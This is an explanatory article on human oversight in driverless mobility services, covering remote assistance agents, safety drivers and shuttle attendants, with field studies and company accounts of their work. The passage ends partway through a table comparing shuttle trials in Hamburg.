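# Human intervention and oversight in automated mobility services

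## The people behind a driverless service

An automated mobility service moves passengers or goods in vehicles that software drives. Examples include robotaxis, automated shuttles, driverless trucks and sidewalk delivery robots, all of which need staff. People prepare the vehicles each morning, answer the software's requests when a situation on the road is unclear, talk to passengers, monitor the fleet and fetch vehicles that cannot move. An intervention is any human act during service that changes the course of a trip or what the vehicle or passenger does next.

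Knowledge of this work comes from companies' descriptions of their own rules and from field researchers who watch and interview the people who do the job. US Senator Edward Markey's office says he sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven operators on February 3, 2026. All seven replied by the end of March: the truck developer Aurora, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which work mainly on passenger vehicles. Such letters are good evidence of what companies tell their staff to do, but much weaker evidence of what staff do in practice.

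### What the software does, and where it stops

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. It performs the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating and responding to the road. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the state's new rules, includes watching for objects, planning maneuvers and signaling in this task, but excludes choosing the destination. So a person who changes a robotaxi's drop-off point is not driving in the technical sense.

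SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's engineering standard, sorts automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel aim for Level 4, at which the automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole dynamic driving task within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which its developer designed it. If a part fails or the vehicle reaches the edge of that domain, a Level 3 system can hand the driving back to a person, with some warning. A Level 4 system must handle the situation without a driver, as CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains.

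An ADS that cannot or should not continue usually brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state intended to reduce the risk of a crash. A robotaxi in this condition can still block a lane, with a passenger who has not reached their destination. Stopping and requesting human help are separate events, though they often occur together. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, links requests for help to triggers, which are circumstances that exceed what the ADS can handle (AVSC, 2023), whereas Waymo says that its ADS also sends requests when it could confidently proceed.

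SAE International assigns automation levels by the roles the designers intended for the system and the human, not by what either does in practice. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control, for example, is still the driver. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, concludes that a vehicle's level has very little to do with how people take part in running it. This seems right, because "Level 4" describes how the driving task is divided between the system and the human, and much of the staff's work lies outside that task.

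### Four activities that people confuse

Public discussion tends to run together four things that a human can do for an automated vehicle.

| Activity | Where the person is | What prompts the person to act | Who performs the dynamic driving task |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-board supervision | In the vehicle | The person notices a problem | The ADS, until the person takes over |
| Remote monitoring | Elsewhere | The person notices a problem in the video or vehicle data | The ADS |
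| Remote assistance | Elsewhere | Usually a request from the ADS | The ADS |
| Remote driving | Elsewhere | A request, or the person's own judgment | The person, in part or in full |

The most useful way to classify these roles is Koopman's test of who must notice a problem. A person who must notice it and intervene is a supervisor. If the automation must notice it and request help, the person is what Koopman calls a decider. On-board operators, including safety drivers and shuttle attendants, are supervisors. Remote assistance agents, as most companies describe them, are deciders. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that its agents answer specific requests and do not continuously watch any vehicle or set of vehicles.

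"Monitoring" can mean different things. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes close attention to one vehicle, which can turn into assistance or driving at any moment, from general oversight of a fleet. In its letter to the senator, Zoox says its remote staff monitor the fleet but are out of the loop until a request arrives, which sounds like general oversight.

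Assistance is harder to distinguish from driving. SAE International defines remote assistance as information that a person elsewhere provides, in response to an event, while the ADS keeps driving. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) point out in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* that telling the ADS what an object is seems to be providing information, yet recognizing objects is part of the dynamic driving task. Koopman raises the same objection about agents who judge the color of a traffic light, and this objection contributes to a dispute over whether agents are really drivers. BSI (2023), the British national standards body, also counts advice to passengers and other road users as remote assistance. Here the term covers only advice to the ADS, and talking to passengers is called passenger support.

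Remote driving means steering, braking or accelerating the vehicle from elsewhere. German law prohibits it, according to Wolf and colleagues. Tesla told the senator that its staff may drive remotely as a last resort. The other six companies wrote that their remote assistance staff do not drive the vehicles.

### One robotaxi trip, from depot to drop-off

The trip described here is a composite, and there may be no company that runs every step this way. Its outline comes from a service day that Wolf and colleagues developed using published research, safety drivers' training documents, interviews and expert discussion, but have not yet tested on the road. Most of the detail comes from the companies' letters, so the steps show which interventions the rules permit, but not how often each one happens.

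1. At the depot, a worker unplugs the car from its charger, checks that it is roadworthy and switches on its sensors and actuators. The first possible intervention is the simplest: the worker can keep back a car that fails the check.

2. The fleet manager, who oversees many vehicles at once, tells a remote assistance agent that the car is ready. (Wolf and colleagues call this second person a remote operator, because the role may include remote driving.) The agent tests the connection, activates the ADS and authorizes departure, then watches the first stretch and disconnects. Wolf and colleagues think later systems could do some of this automatically.

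3. A customer orders a ride. Software handles most of the scheduling. The fleet manager can still reroute the car around a disruption, send it to charge or arrange a replacement.

4. At the pickup, the passenger gets in and the car plays a seat-belt reminder. The reminder does not always hold the car back: on one of the 22 rides that researchers took for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), the car moved off before the passenger had buckled up. Passenger support staff can talk to the rider over the car's audio link. At Tesla the remote staff who do this can also lock or unlock the doors. At Waymo an agent may get a request to check whether the car is occupied or clean.

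5. On the way, the car meets unusual traffic controls beside a crowded curb. The ADS stops and sends a request, together with a plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, and Motional gives the example of two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage. The ADS then checks the surroundings again and does not carry out the maneuver if there is something in the path. Often the agent contributes nothing at all: Waymo wrote that its ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent has answered.

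6. Suppose that no suggestion works. The car stays in a minimal risk condition. A Tesla operator might now drive it remotely, at no more than 10 mph. Motional may send a field crew instead, and in Wolf and colleagues' scheme such a crew drives the vehicle by hand until the ADS can resume, or removes it. After a collision at Waymo, a senior group of agents, the Event Response Team, deals with the police and the rider and arranges towing.

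7. Near the end, the passenger may need a different stop, and remote staff at Tesla can change the destination. Once the passenger has left, small things can still keep the car from its next job. Koopman mentions gig workers whom operations teams call on to close doors that passengers have left ajar. The car then takes another ride or returns to the depot, where staff charge it, clean it and calibrate its sensors.

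Companies use different titles for remote assistance agents. Aurora has remote assistance specialists and Zoox has TeleGuidance tacticians. Motional wrote that it does not use remote assistance operators, but it described agents who do the same job, approving or suggesting paths for the vehicle. One person can also fill more than one role. In a small fleet, a fleet manager might take on a single vehicle's problem and act as its agent for a few minutes, although Wolf and colleagues cite an argument that nobody can do both jobs at once, because each requires a separate understanding of the situation.

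### From the driver's seat to offices and depots

When a vehicle has an on-board operator, that one person is involved at nearly all of these points. The operator supervises the ADS, takes over when necessary, and is the obvious person for a worried passenger or a police officer to talk to. California first permitted driverless testing and deployment on April 2, 2018 (California State Assembly, 2026). That August, Waymo's *Getting ready for more early riders in Phoenix* (2018) reported that the company had just doubled the size of an operations center in Chandler, Arizona, making room for more test drivers, fleet operations staff and rider support.

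A driverless service divides the vehicle operator's job between software and several groups of staff. Wolf and colleagues recorded what safety drivers did at two locations and expected Level 4 software to take over many of the tasks, such as judging when a junction or crosswalk is clear. Staff handle the rest, with agents deciding what to do in unusual situations, passenger support talking with riders, fleet managers coordinating, and field crews and depot staff doing the physical work. Aurora (2026) wrote that it had retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial licenses, as remote assistance specialists.

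The duty to notice trouble is the part of the on-board operator's job that is most easily lost. An on-board operator who feels a jolt or sees a child near the curb can act without a request. An agent who waits for requests sees only the situations that the ADS has flagged, so an error that the ADS does not detect will not reach that agent. A fleet manager who spots an anomaly, a passenger who presses the help button, or a bystander who calls the company has to catch it instead. This limit comes from the design of request-based assistance and would remain even if every agent were excellent.

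Companies prefer to talk about the other jobs that driverless services create. According to Fortune (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, thinks people will move from the driver's seat to work behind the scenes. Waymo's letter similarly describes the agents, about 70 on duty for some 3,000 vehicles, as a small part of the staff, and lists mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security guards among the rest. Ride-hailing drivers are anxious about robotaxis, so the company has a reason to stress these jobs. The letter does not give the pay or hours of the depot jobs, and Waymo is not always the employer. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* relays an anonymous interview with a San Francisco depot worker who was employed by a contractor, Transdev.

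### Ethnography and invisible work

Ethnography is the study of what people do through sustained observation and conversation where they do it. Anthropologists made it their central method, and from the 1980s researchers used it in offices and control rooms to find out how people work with machines. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, studied people struggling with a photocopier that had a built-in help system. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she argued that people draw on plans as they act, but that plans do not determine what they do. Christian Heath and Paul Luff later studied control rooms on the London Underground, where colleagues coordinated partly by overhearing one another. A robotaxi operations center is a similar workplace, and its written procedures probably also leave out much of what its staff do.

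Invisible work is work that a service depends on but that its users or managers do not see, or that its public descriptions leave out. The sociologist Arlene Kaplan Daniels used the phrase in 1987 for labor such as housework and volunteering, which people often do not count as work. Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss applied the idea to workplace computing in 1999. Some of the work behind delivery robots is literally hidden. During fieldwork for *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), researchers met street operators who manually drove the robots to their waiting places each morning and wore casual clothes and face masks to blend into the crowd. The operators hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their orders and came out only when a customer had trouble. The study calls this "staged autonomy."

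Robotaxi companies have been more open about their remote workers than *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Markey's office, suggests. It describes the industry's reliance on these workers as largely unknown to the public before his investigation, but Aurora says it has discussed remote assistance publicly since 2019, and Zoox has posted videos of its tacticians' tools. Sometimes passengers see work that managers don't know about. For a firm trying to run a safe service, this is a worse problem than work that managers know about but passengers don't see, because managers cannot staff, train for or correct what they do not know their people are doing.

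In the example of the car at the crowded curb, the ADS proposed a path, an agent approved it, and the ADS checked it again and drove it. A fleet manager had kept the car in service on that street. If the car gets through, the firm knows that nothing went wrong, but not whether the approval was sound. The example raises the questions of who decides what during service and how the firm can tell whether they decided well.

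## How researchers observe this work

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the agent's approval at the crowded curb was sound. The firm's log probably records the request, the answer and the time between them. It probably doesn't show what the agent looked at first, or whether the agent studied the plan or approved it because such plans usually turn out fine. Researchers try to learn these things by observing and filming the work, asking agents about it, and riding in the vehicles. The method they choose limits what they can claim.

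### Watching and riding along

In participant observation, a researcher spends time where the work happens and takes some part in it. A ride-along is participant observation in a moving vehicle, beside the person doing the job. Researchers jot notes on the spot and write them out in full soon afterwards, often using photographs and voice memos. To analyze the notes, they read them many times, label passages (coding), group the labels into themes, and go back to the field with the questions that come up.

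Bornschlegl (2022) worked this way in Vienna for his master's thesis, *Re-assembling mobility for automated public transport*. It follows the auto.Bus trial, in which two small shuttles from the French manufacturer Navya ran between a metro station and the housing blocks of Seestadt, a new district, from June 2019 to June 2021. Each shuttle had an on-board operator from Wiener Linien, the city's transport company. Bornschlegl made four field visits. On the first, he arrived in the afternoon, found that the shuttles ran only from eight until noon, and walked the route instead, photographing the stops and their equipment.

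When Bornschlegl did ride, he saw the same routine repeatedly. The shuttle drove itself for less than a minute at a time, by his guess, and then stopped. The operator looked up and down the road and pressed a touchscreen button to start it again. Once, the shuttle braked so hard at a crossing that it almost threw Bornschlegl off his seat, though the road looked clear. Near a construction site, where a truck blocked the way, the operator steered the shuttle to the terminus with a video-game controller. Navya and Wiener Linien called these vehicles autonomous in their publicity, but a morning on board showed how often they relied on the operator.

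An observer can also disturb the work. A notice at the stop told passengers not to talk to the operator during the ride, but Bornschlegl admits he broke this rule many times. The operators seemed to enjoy explaining their job, but talking took some of the attention they needed for the road. His memory was a problem too. He thought the shuttles drove more smoothly than a year before, until an operator told him that basically nothing had changed. He also struggled to recall the exact order of stops, glances and button presses, because the routine was so regular that his attention slipped. Because he rode during the pandemic, he met almost no other passengers, so his notes contain little about how operators deal with them.

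### Interviews and workplace analysis

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher brings a list of topics but lets the order and the follow-up questions vary. The researcher makes an audio recording and a transcript, and codes them in the same way as field notes. Interviews let researchers study events they can no longer observe. The trial was already routine when Bornschlegl started his fieldwork, so he asked the people who had built it how it came about. He held five interviews, which lasted about five and a half hours in total. Four were with staff of Wiener Linien, a research institute, a road safety association and a local mobility lab, one for each organisation, and the fifth was with an on-board operator.

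The setting affected Bornschlegl's interviews. He spoke to the four institutional interviewees over video calls, and they began with short, formal statements. The operator met him in the shuttles' garage, showed him around and took him on a private ride. This was his only chance to see the part of the operation that passengers don't see, but the recording was so noisy that he struggled to transcribe it.

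Bornschlegl finds some reassurance in his interviewees' similar stories, which he used to verify his findings. Their agreement is weaker support than it may appear, because all five had worked on or alongside the same project, and people who have explained a project together for years can easily come to share one version of it.

Researchers also use interviews to gather cases before a service exists or can be observed. *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* draws on interviews with 13 safety experts at the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham, England, to catalogue situations in which remote staff might have to step in. People who design the staff's workstations need such a list, but it contains only what experienced people foresee or remember. It cannot show how often each situation occurs or how well an agent would handle it.

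Workplace analysis starts from the job instead of the person. The analyst establishes who does which task, which screens, tools and procedures they use, and who has to talk to whom when something fails. The results are task descriptions, timelines, floor plans and diagrams of how information moves. Wolf and colleagues' record of safety drivers' tasks comes close to this. It is usually most useful to compare the task on paper with how people perform it. The method suits repeated tasks that can be named and tends to miss other work. For example, a dispatcher in an ordinary bus control room may know that a driver passes a certain corner on the way home, and phone that driver to help a bus stuck there. A task list would probably omit this, and an analyst who came on a quiet day would not see it.

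### Video-ethnography

In video-ethnography, the researcher takes notes as in other ethnography but also films people at work, then watches short stretches of the film many times. Much of the video research on automated vehicles draws on two related traditions in sociology. Ethnomethodology, which the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel founded, is the study of the methods ordinary people use to understand one another and to make their own actions understandable. For example, people waiting in line show who is next by where they stand, so nobody has to announce a rule. Conversation analysis, which Harvey Sacks founded, is the study of such methods in talk. Analysts look above all at how people respond to what was just said. If someone asks "Is it clear?" and a colleague answers "Go ahead," the answer shows that the colleague took the question as a request for permission. The analyst can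 therefore work from what people made plain to each other without guessing at their thoughts.

*Breaking Ground*, a paper by Mlynář, Nanchen and Ehrenzeller for a Swiss conference in January 2025, applies this approach to a delivery van that the start-up LOXO was testing with the parcel service Planzer. According to the Swiss Federal Roads Office (FEDRO) in its *Overview of ongoing intelligent mobility pilot trials in Switzerland* (2025), the van is a converted Volkswagen that carries goods from Planzer's hub to 14 distribution points in Bern, over 67 kilometers of public road.

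The researchers filmed on two visits. In June 2024, LOXO's project manager showed them the van in Fribourg, where it was in for maintenance. In October, three weeks after the tests had begun, they rode along in Bern with one of the company's founders. At the start of the ride, the founder phoned a developer in the Fribourg labs, and the two stayed on the line for more than 40 minutes while the van made two round trips to a small depot about two kilometers away. On the first trip, the developer tried remote driving, which LOXO calls teleoperation. On the second, one of the developer's colleagues tested new software for choosing the van's speed.

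During the ride the founder remarked that remote driving was "a bit scary," because the van seems to go 15 to 20 km/h faster than it does. The developer said later that the main difficulty was that movement felt physically different. He was a skilled remote driver, but this was only his second attempt with this van on this road, and he did not yet feel very confident. Mlynář and colleagues conclude that a remote driver depends on how well the screens substitute for what a driver in the seat would feel. This conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one session and a few people's accounts of it.

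The paper describes four steps of analysis, in which the researchers notice something of interest in the film, collect similar moments, compare them systematically, and describe exactly what people do in them. *Breaking Ground* is a short report of first findings and includes no transcript. Its clearest evidence is what LOXO's staff told the researchers during and after the rides, which careful interviewers might also have learned.

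The stop-and-go routine on the Vienna shuttle better shows what film could add. Bornschlegl worked mainly from notes, photographs and voice memos, so the table shows how a conversation analyst with a camera would treat the moments he describes. The analyst would transcribe a few seconds onto parallel lines, one each for talk, the vehicle's movements and sounds, and the operator's eyes and hands. The usual conventions, which Gail Jefferson developed for talk, mark silences to the tenth of a second and show where speakers overlap.

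| Moment | What the analyst transcribes | How the analyst reads it from what follows |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle stops and may sound a signal | When it stops, how long the sound lasts, where the operator is looking | The operator sits up, and so treats the stop as a call to check something |
| The operator looks both ways | When each glance begins and ends, and who is on the road | The hand goes to the screen only afterwards, so the look serves as a check before moving |
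| The operator presses the button | The time between the last glance and the press, and any talk during it | The shuttle moves off, and nobody on board treats the press as odd |
| The shuttle drives on | Where the operator looks now | The operator goes on watching the road, and so does not treat the job as finished |

One such sequence proves little, so the analyst would collect dozens of stops and look for the ones that differ, such as a stop where the operator's hand moves before the second glance or one where a passenger asks a question just before the press. Bornschlegl hoped that the operator knew what he was doing and was not just pressing the button mindlessly, but he had no way to tell. Timed recordings would at least show whether the check was getting shorter over a shift, although they could not show what the operator had taken in.

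An interview would not help much here. An operator can sincerely say "I always look first" without knowing that at some stops their hand is already moving when they look. Mlynář and colleagues point out that people do not usually reflect on such details or talk about them. Ordinary interview transcripts also leave out details of speech. Bornschlegl omitted pauses and intonation, which was reasonable for his questions, but a conversation analyst would have kept both.

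Researchers have mostly filmed the street. *On the Road with an Autonomous Passenger Shuttle*, a study of an early public shuttle in the Swiss town of Sion, combined interviews about the attitudes of shopkeepers, residents, pedestrians and drivers with video of how drivers negotiate who moves next. Neither method could have produced the other's findings. *Stopping Aside* examines in detail how pedestrians, alone or in groups, step to the side, stop and let an approaching shuttle pass. In *Designing Robot Sound-In-Interaction*, Pelikan and Jung (2023) used video analysis in designing sounds for shuttle buses. They stress that designers have to think about where a sound falls in a sequence of actions, since people hear a beep as a reaction to whatever has just happened.

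Filming interviews can also capture gestures that an audio recording would miss. *Embodying driverless shuttles* (2025) draws on 25 interviews with former safety operators of Swiss shuttles, filmed in 2024, mostly at the places where the shuttles had run. The operators used a palm or a phone to represent the shuttle when they explained how it gave way or overtook, and they used their whole bodies to describe a sudden emergency stop. However, they were working from memory, sometimes several years after the events.

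A minute of film can take hours to transcribe, so researchers tend to study few cases and learn little about how common anything is. A camera also misses what lies outside its frame. To study remote driving, a team would have to film both ends of the connection and synchronize the two recordings. Filming in a remote assistance center would capture passengers and passers-by on the screens, none of whom had agreed to take part.

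### The researcher as passenger

Researchers can study a robotaxi service most easily as passengers, because anyone can book a ride where one operates. In autoethnography, researchers treat their own experience as data. They write down what happened to them and how it felt, then analyze these accounts as they would someone else's. Bornschlegl's notes from Seestadt are partly autoethnographic. Deng and He used the method more formally for the 22 robotaxi rides mentioned earlier. They rode in three Chinese cities between October 2025 and January 2026, varying the time of day, weather, traffic, seat and robotaxi company. Deng took 12 of the rides alone and the other 10 with He.

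The researchers kept a three-part diary entry for every ride. They first recorded the circumstances, including the weather, the waiting time and their mood. During the ride, they captured their reactions in voice memos, short notes, screenshots or video. Afterwards, they wrote a longer account, with prompts to describe anything surprising, how the ride felt physically, how they had understood the car's behavior, and how the ride compared with earlier ones.

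They also interviewed 18 passengers, aged 19 to 29, in voice calls that averaged just under an hour, and checked what these people said against the diaries. Some interviewees believed that the cabin camera worked only during calls and did not record. Deng and He found that this was a misunderstanding but kept it in their results as evidence of what passengers believe. Others said that the cars had no heated seats, but the researchers had since ridden in some that did. However, Deng coded the diaries with categories that the pair had already drawn from the interviews, so the diaries were more likely to refine the interview themes than to overturn them. The researchers also acknowledge that someone riding for research may not behave like an ordinary passenger.

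A researcher riding in the back seat can learn about the passenger's role, including what passengers must do at each stage of a ride and whether anyone has told them how to act in an emergency, but can observe little of what the staff do. When the car hesitates behind a parked truck, the researcher cannot tell whether the ADS is working out a path or an agent is approving one. A passenger who calls for help does not know how many other calls the person answering is handling or what instructions are on that person's screen. Riding along cannot establish how often people intervene, whether a study covers twenty-two rides or two hundred.

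### Getting in

Access largely determines which of these methods a researcher can use. Anyone can ride a public shuttle during its operating hours, but a remote assistance center is a private office with live video and unreleased software, and the firm decides who may enter. As of October 2026, there appears to be no ethnography of a large robotaxi firm's remote assistance center by a researcher who neither works for the firm nor needs its consent to publish. Outsiders learn about daily work in these centers mainly from the firms and from workers who have talked to reporters.

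Some researchers observe this work by joining a company. Nissan hired social scientists for its research center in Silicon Valley, and *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that the company wanted results that engineers could turn into algorithms. The team found this hard because the behavior they studied, such as how a driver and a pedestrian settle who goes first, does not come in the form of rules. Stayton, Cefkin and Zhang, who all had posts at the center, published a study of how users of self-driving cars experience autonomy, *Autonomous Individuals in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). Employment gives researchers time, colleagues to question and access to technology that outsiders cannot see, but it also gives the employer a say in what they study. A carmaker has more reason to fund research on how pedestrians will react to its cars than on whether its own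 remote staff have too much to do.

Brown and Osborn (2019), in *The Human Agency Driverless Cars Must Preserve*, describe a project that their consulting firm, ReD Associates, began in 2016 for a carmaker they call "A Auto." The client wanted to know what people would value in a driverless car. The researchers had planned to ride in driverless vehicles at the client's test grounds but dropped the plan for logistical reasons. Over five weeks, they followed 32 people and five businesses with vehicle fleets, in five cities, and observed how these people and businesses got around. The researchers also spent half a day to a day with each of seven other automated systems, including a surgical robot, a self-driving farm system, a flight simulator and a robot vacuum cleaner.

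Studying stand-ins was sensible because nobody could yet use the car, and it produced at least one finding relevant to oversight. People who worked with the stand-in systems wanted to keep an overview, and one user of the surgical system feared that without it they would be unable to intervene after a mistake. But the finding may not apply to remote assistance agents, who work through a queue of requests from vehicles, whereas surgeons and farmers use their machines for their own purposes. Brown and Osborn thought afterwards that taxis, carpools and shared rides would also have been useful stand-ins. They also acknowledge that the client sometimes struggled to turn such general results into designs. Readers outside the company cannot judge the main result, because the central model of people's needs is confidential and the published case gives only three secondary principles.

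Even independent researchers usually depend on the company for what they see. At LOXO, the project manager gave the tour and a founder ran the test drive. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded the research, but LOXO's staff still chose the van, route and day for the visit. Research done this way can still be unflattering to the company. Mlynář and colleagues name the developer who said he did not feel confident, and quote the project manager's comment that remote driving was "pretty hard with the current system."

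A founder risks less by speaking that candidly than an hourly worker does. An on-board operator in a trial is helping to test a technology meant to make the job unnecessary, and may reasonably wonder who will read the transcript. Leaving out names gives limited protection. Bornschlegl omitted them but gave each person's institution, and he concedes that he could not promise full confidentiality because many people on the project knew one another. A colleague could probably identify the only operator he interviewed for the thesis. Full anonymity, which the San Francisco depot worker had, protects the source but makes the account harder for readers to check. Researchers can also wait until people have left the job, as the Swiss team did with its 25 former operators. They may get franker answers, but the memories will be older.

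Researchers who wait too long have nothing left to observe. When Bornschlegl returned to Seestadt in July 2021, workers had removed the shuttle stops and left patches of fresh cement. In Switzerland, FEDRO's *Pilot schemes* requires a final report within six months of the end of each trial, which should preserve some of the experience. But *Embodying driverless shuttles* finds that the final reports on ten Swiss shuttle trials between 2016 and 2022 rarely acknowledge the staff's routine work.

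Even a trial that continues can change while researchers are studying it. FEDRO describes a first phase in Bern in which a safety driver monitors the van from the driver's seat. In a later phase, an operator takes over most of the monitoring and the safety driver stays as a fallback. Film from the first weeks cannot show how the operator took over.

Public funding might give researchers more access. In December 2025 the Swiss Federal Roads Office (FEDRO) published *Deployment of operators to monitor and support driverless vehicles* (2025), a call for research with a budget of 350,000 Swiss francs. Because FEDRO also authorizes trials, it is in a better position than a university to ask a company for access, although the call does not guarantee that researchers will be able to observe a control room.

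### Letters, filings and accident reports

Documents can supply some of what researchers cannot observe directly. The seven letters from companies to Senator Markey cover a wider range than any ethnographer could. They give staff numbers, job titles and rules, and they put each company's account on the public record, where later evidence can contradict it. A researcher can use them to prepare for a visit or to decide what to look for from the street.

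Researchers also use counts from companies' filings with regulators. Companies must report certain crashes to the federal government, and California has long collected reports on how often people take over from the software in test vehicles. These figures cover whole fleets over long periods, but they depend on how the regulator defines an event. They may omit an agent's approval of a lane change that ends well, and reported takeovers may fall because of better software, easier routes or a narrower reading of the definition.

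Accident investigators get closest to the work. The US National Transportation Safety Board can compel companies to produce records and interview the people involved. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the board's investigators used video from inside the car to trace where the safety driver had been looking. No academic researcher had that kind of access to the company. But the board investigated because someone had died, and its reconstruction is most detailed for the minutes before the crash. It cannot show how the same staff behaved on the many trips when their attention wandered and nothing happened.

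None of these documents describes an uneventful hour in a remote assistance center. Waymo's agents often see a request resolve itself before they answer. They might still study every scene, or they might learn to wait a moment in case the next request resolves itself too. The company's letter and logs could be accurate either way, so someone would have to sit beside the agents to find out which they do.

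## Operators on board: safety drivers and shuttle attendants

An on-board operator watches both the road and the ADS and tries to anticipate where the ADS will fail. If a failure seems close, the operator takes over or presses a button to make the vehicle wait or proceed. Once the difficulty has passed, the operator hands the driving back to the ADS, records what happened, and resumes watching.

Six bus drivers went through this cycle many times a day on an automated minibus in Oxfordshire, England. *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst, 2024) reports interviews with them and the man who trained them. The minibus ran on a 12-minute circuit of a business park for five weeks in early 2023. That summer it ran to a railway station for seven weeks, at up to 40 mph. It tended to brake harshly near the entrance to an old power station, so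 one operator often took control just before it. Operators usually took over by pressing the brake. When they handed back control, the minibus accelerated quickly to 20 mph, which frightened one operator at first. The operators also filled in feedback forms for Fusion Processing, the company that built the ADS. One operator explained that touching the on-screen icons in the wrong order could make the minibus brake hard, and the company fixed the fault.

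Many of these takeovers had little to do with safety. Operators took over to spare passengers a sudden stop or, in heavy traffic, to avoid holding up the cars behind. When the minibus was empty or the road was quiet, they let the ADS drive almost the whole route. A count of takeovers therefore partly measures how busy the road was and how considerate the operator was.

The term "on-board operator" covers two different jobs. A safety driver sits at the wheel of a car that a company is testing, and engineers can study each takeover for a possible fault. A shuttle attendant supervises a small bus in public service, often with a joystick or game controller instead of a steering wheel, and also helps people board, answers their questions and deals with other road users. The Oxfordshire operators did some of both jobs, testing a new vehicle from an ordinary driver's seat while carrying passengers,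 usually with a colleague on board to talk to the passengers.

### What safety drivers learn, and what they answer for

Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies between March and July 2022 for *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023). Most had previously driven for a living, many for ride-hailing platforms. They tested Level 3 and Level 4 cars. Neither kind could handle everything on a public road, so the drivers always had to judge whether the car would cope, and take over before it got into danger.

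The companies trained new drivers for weeks or months, first on closed courses and then on city streets. One driver recalled three strict exams, which about half the group failed. The lessons covered how to operate the car and what to do after an accident, but most companies explained little about how the ADS worked. Some drivers learned this from engineers who rode with them and needed help.

Chu and colleagues describe three stages in how the drivers adjusted their trust. Before they started the job, their ideas about the cars came from the news and social media, so some expected too much of the cars and others were afraid to get in. Training quickly corrected both errors. After that, the drivers learned mainly by experience. One knew from training that the radar often missed low objects, but found it hard to act on this when an obstacle suddenly appeared, and thought that being frightened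 was a better way to learn it. Another needed about a year to get to know the car. A software update could make some of this knowledge outdated. The engineers gave only a rough idea of what had changed, and the drivers had to discover the rest in traffic.

Companies disagreed about how soon a driver should take over. Some wanted drivers to wait so that engineers could see what the ADS would do. Others told drivers to act as soon as anything felt wrong. Most drivers followed their company's policy in ordinary situations and their instincts in an emergency. Twenty-one of the 26 drivers said they would rather have control in a risky situation even if the ADS might be making the right decision. This is understandable, since they would be in any crash and might be blamed for it, but some takeovers may replace a good decision with a worse one.

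Safety drivers also face risks that other people in the industry create. They take the car onto the road after the programmers, hardware makers and assemblers have finished, so they are the first to encounter any remaining mistakes. One driver almost hit an obstacle in a car that a remote engineer had wrongly declared fixed. Chu and colleagues suggest that developers may have felt less responsible for how the cars behaved because they did not have to join the road tests. That is plausible, but the researchers interviewed no developers, so the drivers' complaints are the only evidence for it.

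Drivers also took much of the blame. When the ADS broke a traffic law, the driver lost license points. One driver's company paid some monetary compensation, but it could not restore the points, and a poor record can make it harder to find other driving work. Eight drivers said that their companies would punish or even fire them for an accident. One said that a driver who takes over just before a crash may share responsibility for it, but a driver who does not take over has failed to do the job. Two-thirds of the drivers thought that their company assigned responsibility unfairly. One had complained several times about how the car behaved at a particular intersection, but it still behaved the same way.

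These 26 people may not be typical, since the researchers found some of them through personal contacts, and drivers in a sensitive job may have held back criticism. When the interviews took place, Chinese rules required a human supervisor in every automated car tested on public roads. Since then, several companies, at least in the United States, have removed the safety driver from some of their cars. But where a company still tests new software with a safety driver, the driver has to find out how the car's behavior has changed.

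### What shuttle attendants do besides driving

For *Understanding Operator Influence in Automated Urban Shuttle Buses*, Schuß and colleagues (2022) spent 12 hours on board with three attendants in the German towns of Kelheim and Kronach and interviewed two chief operators. The shuttles mostly carried tourists on short routes. Among the six roles the researchers identified, attendants were technicians when they cleaned the sensors, supervisors when they told passengers to fasten their seat belts, and informants when they explained why the shuttle had stopped. They were also drivers when they steered the shuttle back onto its route with a joystick, which took practice because the ADS could resume only from the exact position.

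The other two roles had even less to do with the ADS. Attendants controlled traffic, because drivers behind the slow shuttle often hesitated to overtake until someone waved them past. They also asked people not to park in the shuttle's way. One attendant called the sixth role "psychologist." Many passengers were nervous, and this attendant liked to ask whether it was their first time on an autonomous bus and answer "me too" if they said yes.

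The 40 people who answered the researchers' online questionnaire hardly mentioned this reassurance. Of these, 55% saw the operator mainly as a source of information, and 68% said they would use a shuttle without an operator. However, the researchers recruited them partly through a university newsletter, and people who have never been in a shuttle when it braked for no visible reason may underestimate how much they would welcome an explanation.

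Attendants often did all this with poor equipment. Schrank, Kettwich and Oehl (2024), in *Aiding Automated Shuttles with Their Driving Tasks as an On-Board Operator*, analyzed the attendants' workplace in three living labs (trials on public streets with real passengers). They interviewed nine attendants, three from each lab, in October 2021. Researchers had already ridden along on 32 trips to see how often the attendants intervened.

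| Living lab | Typical interventions | Main controls | Interventions per hour | Share of time in manual mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAT, in a new district of central Hamburg | Steering past badly parked vehicles, keeping clear of obstacles, approving lane changes | Fixed station with screens, buttons and a joystick | 6 | 18% |
| RealLabHH, in suburban Hamburg | Approving departure at junctions and after sudden braking, steering past obstacles close to the path | Joystick panel hung from the neck, several separate screens | 30 | 6% |
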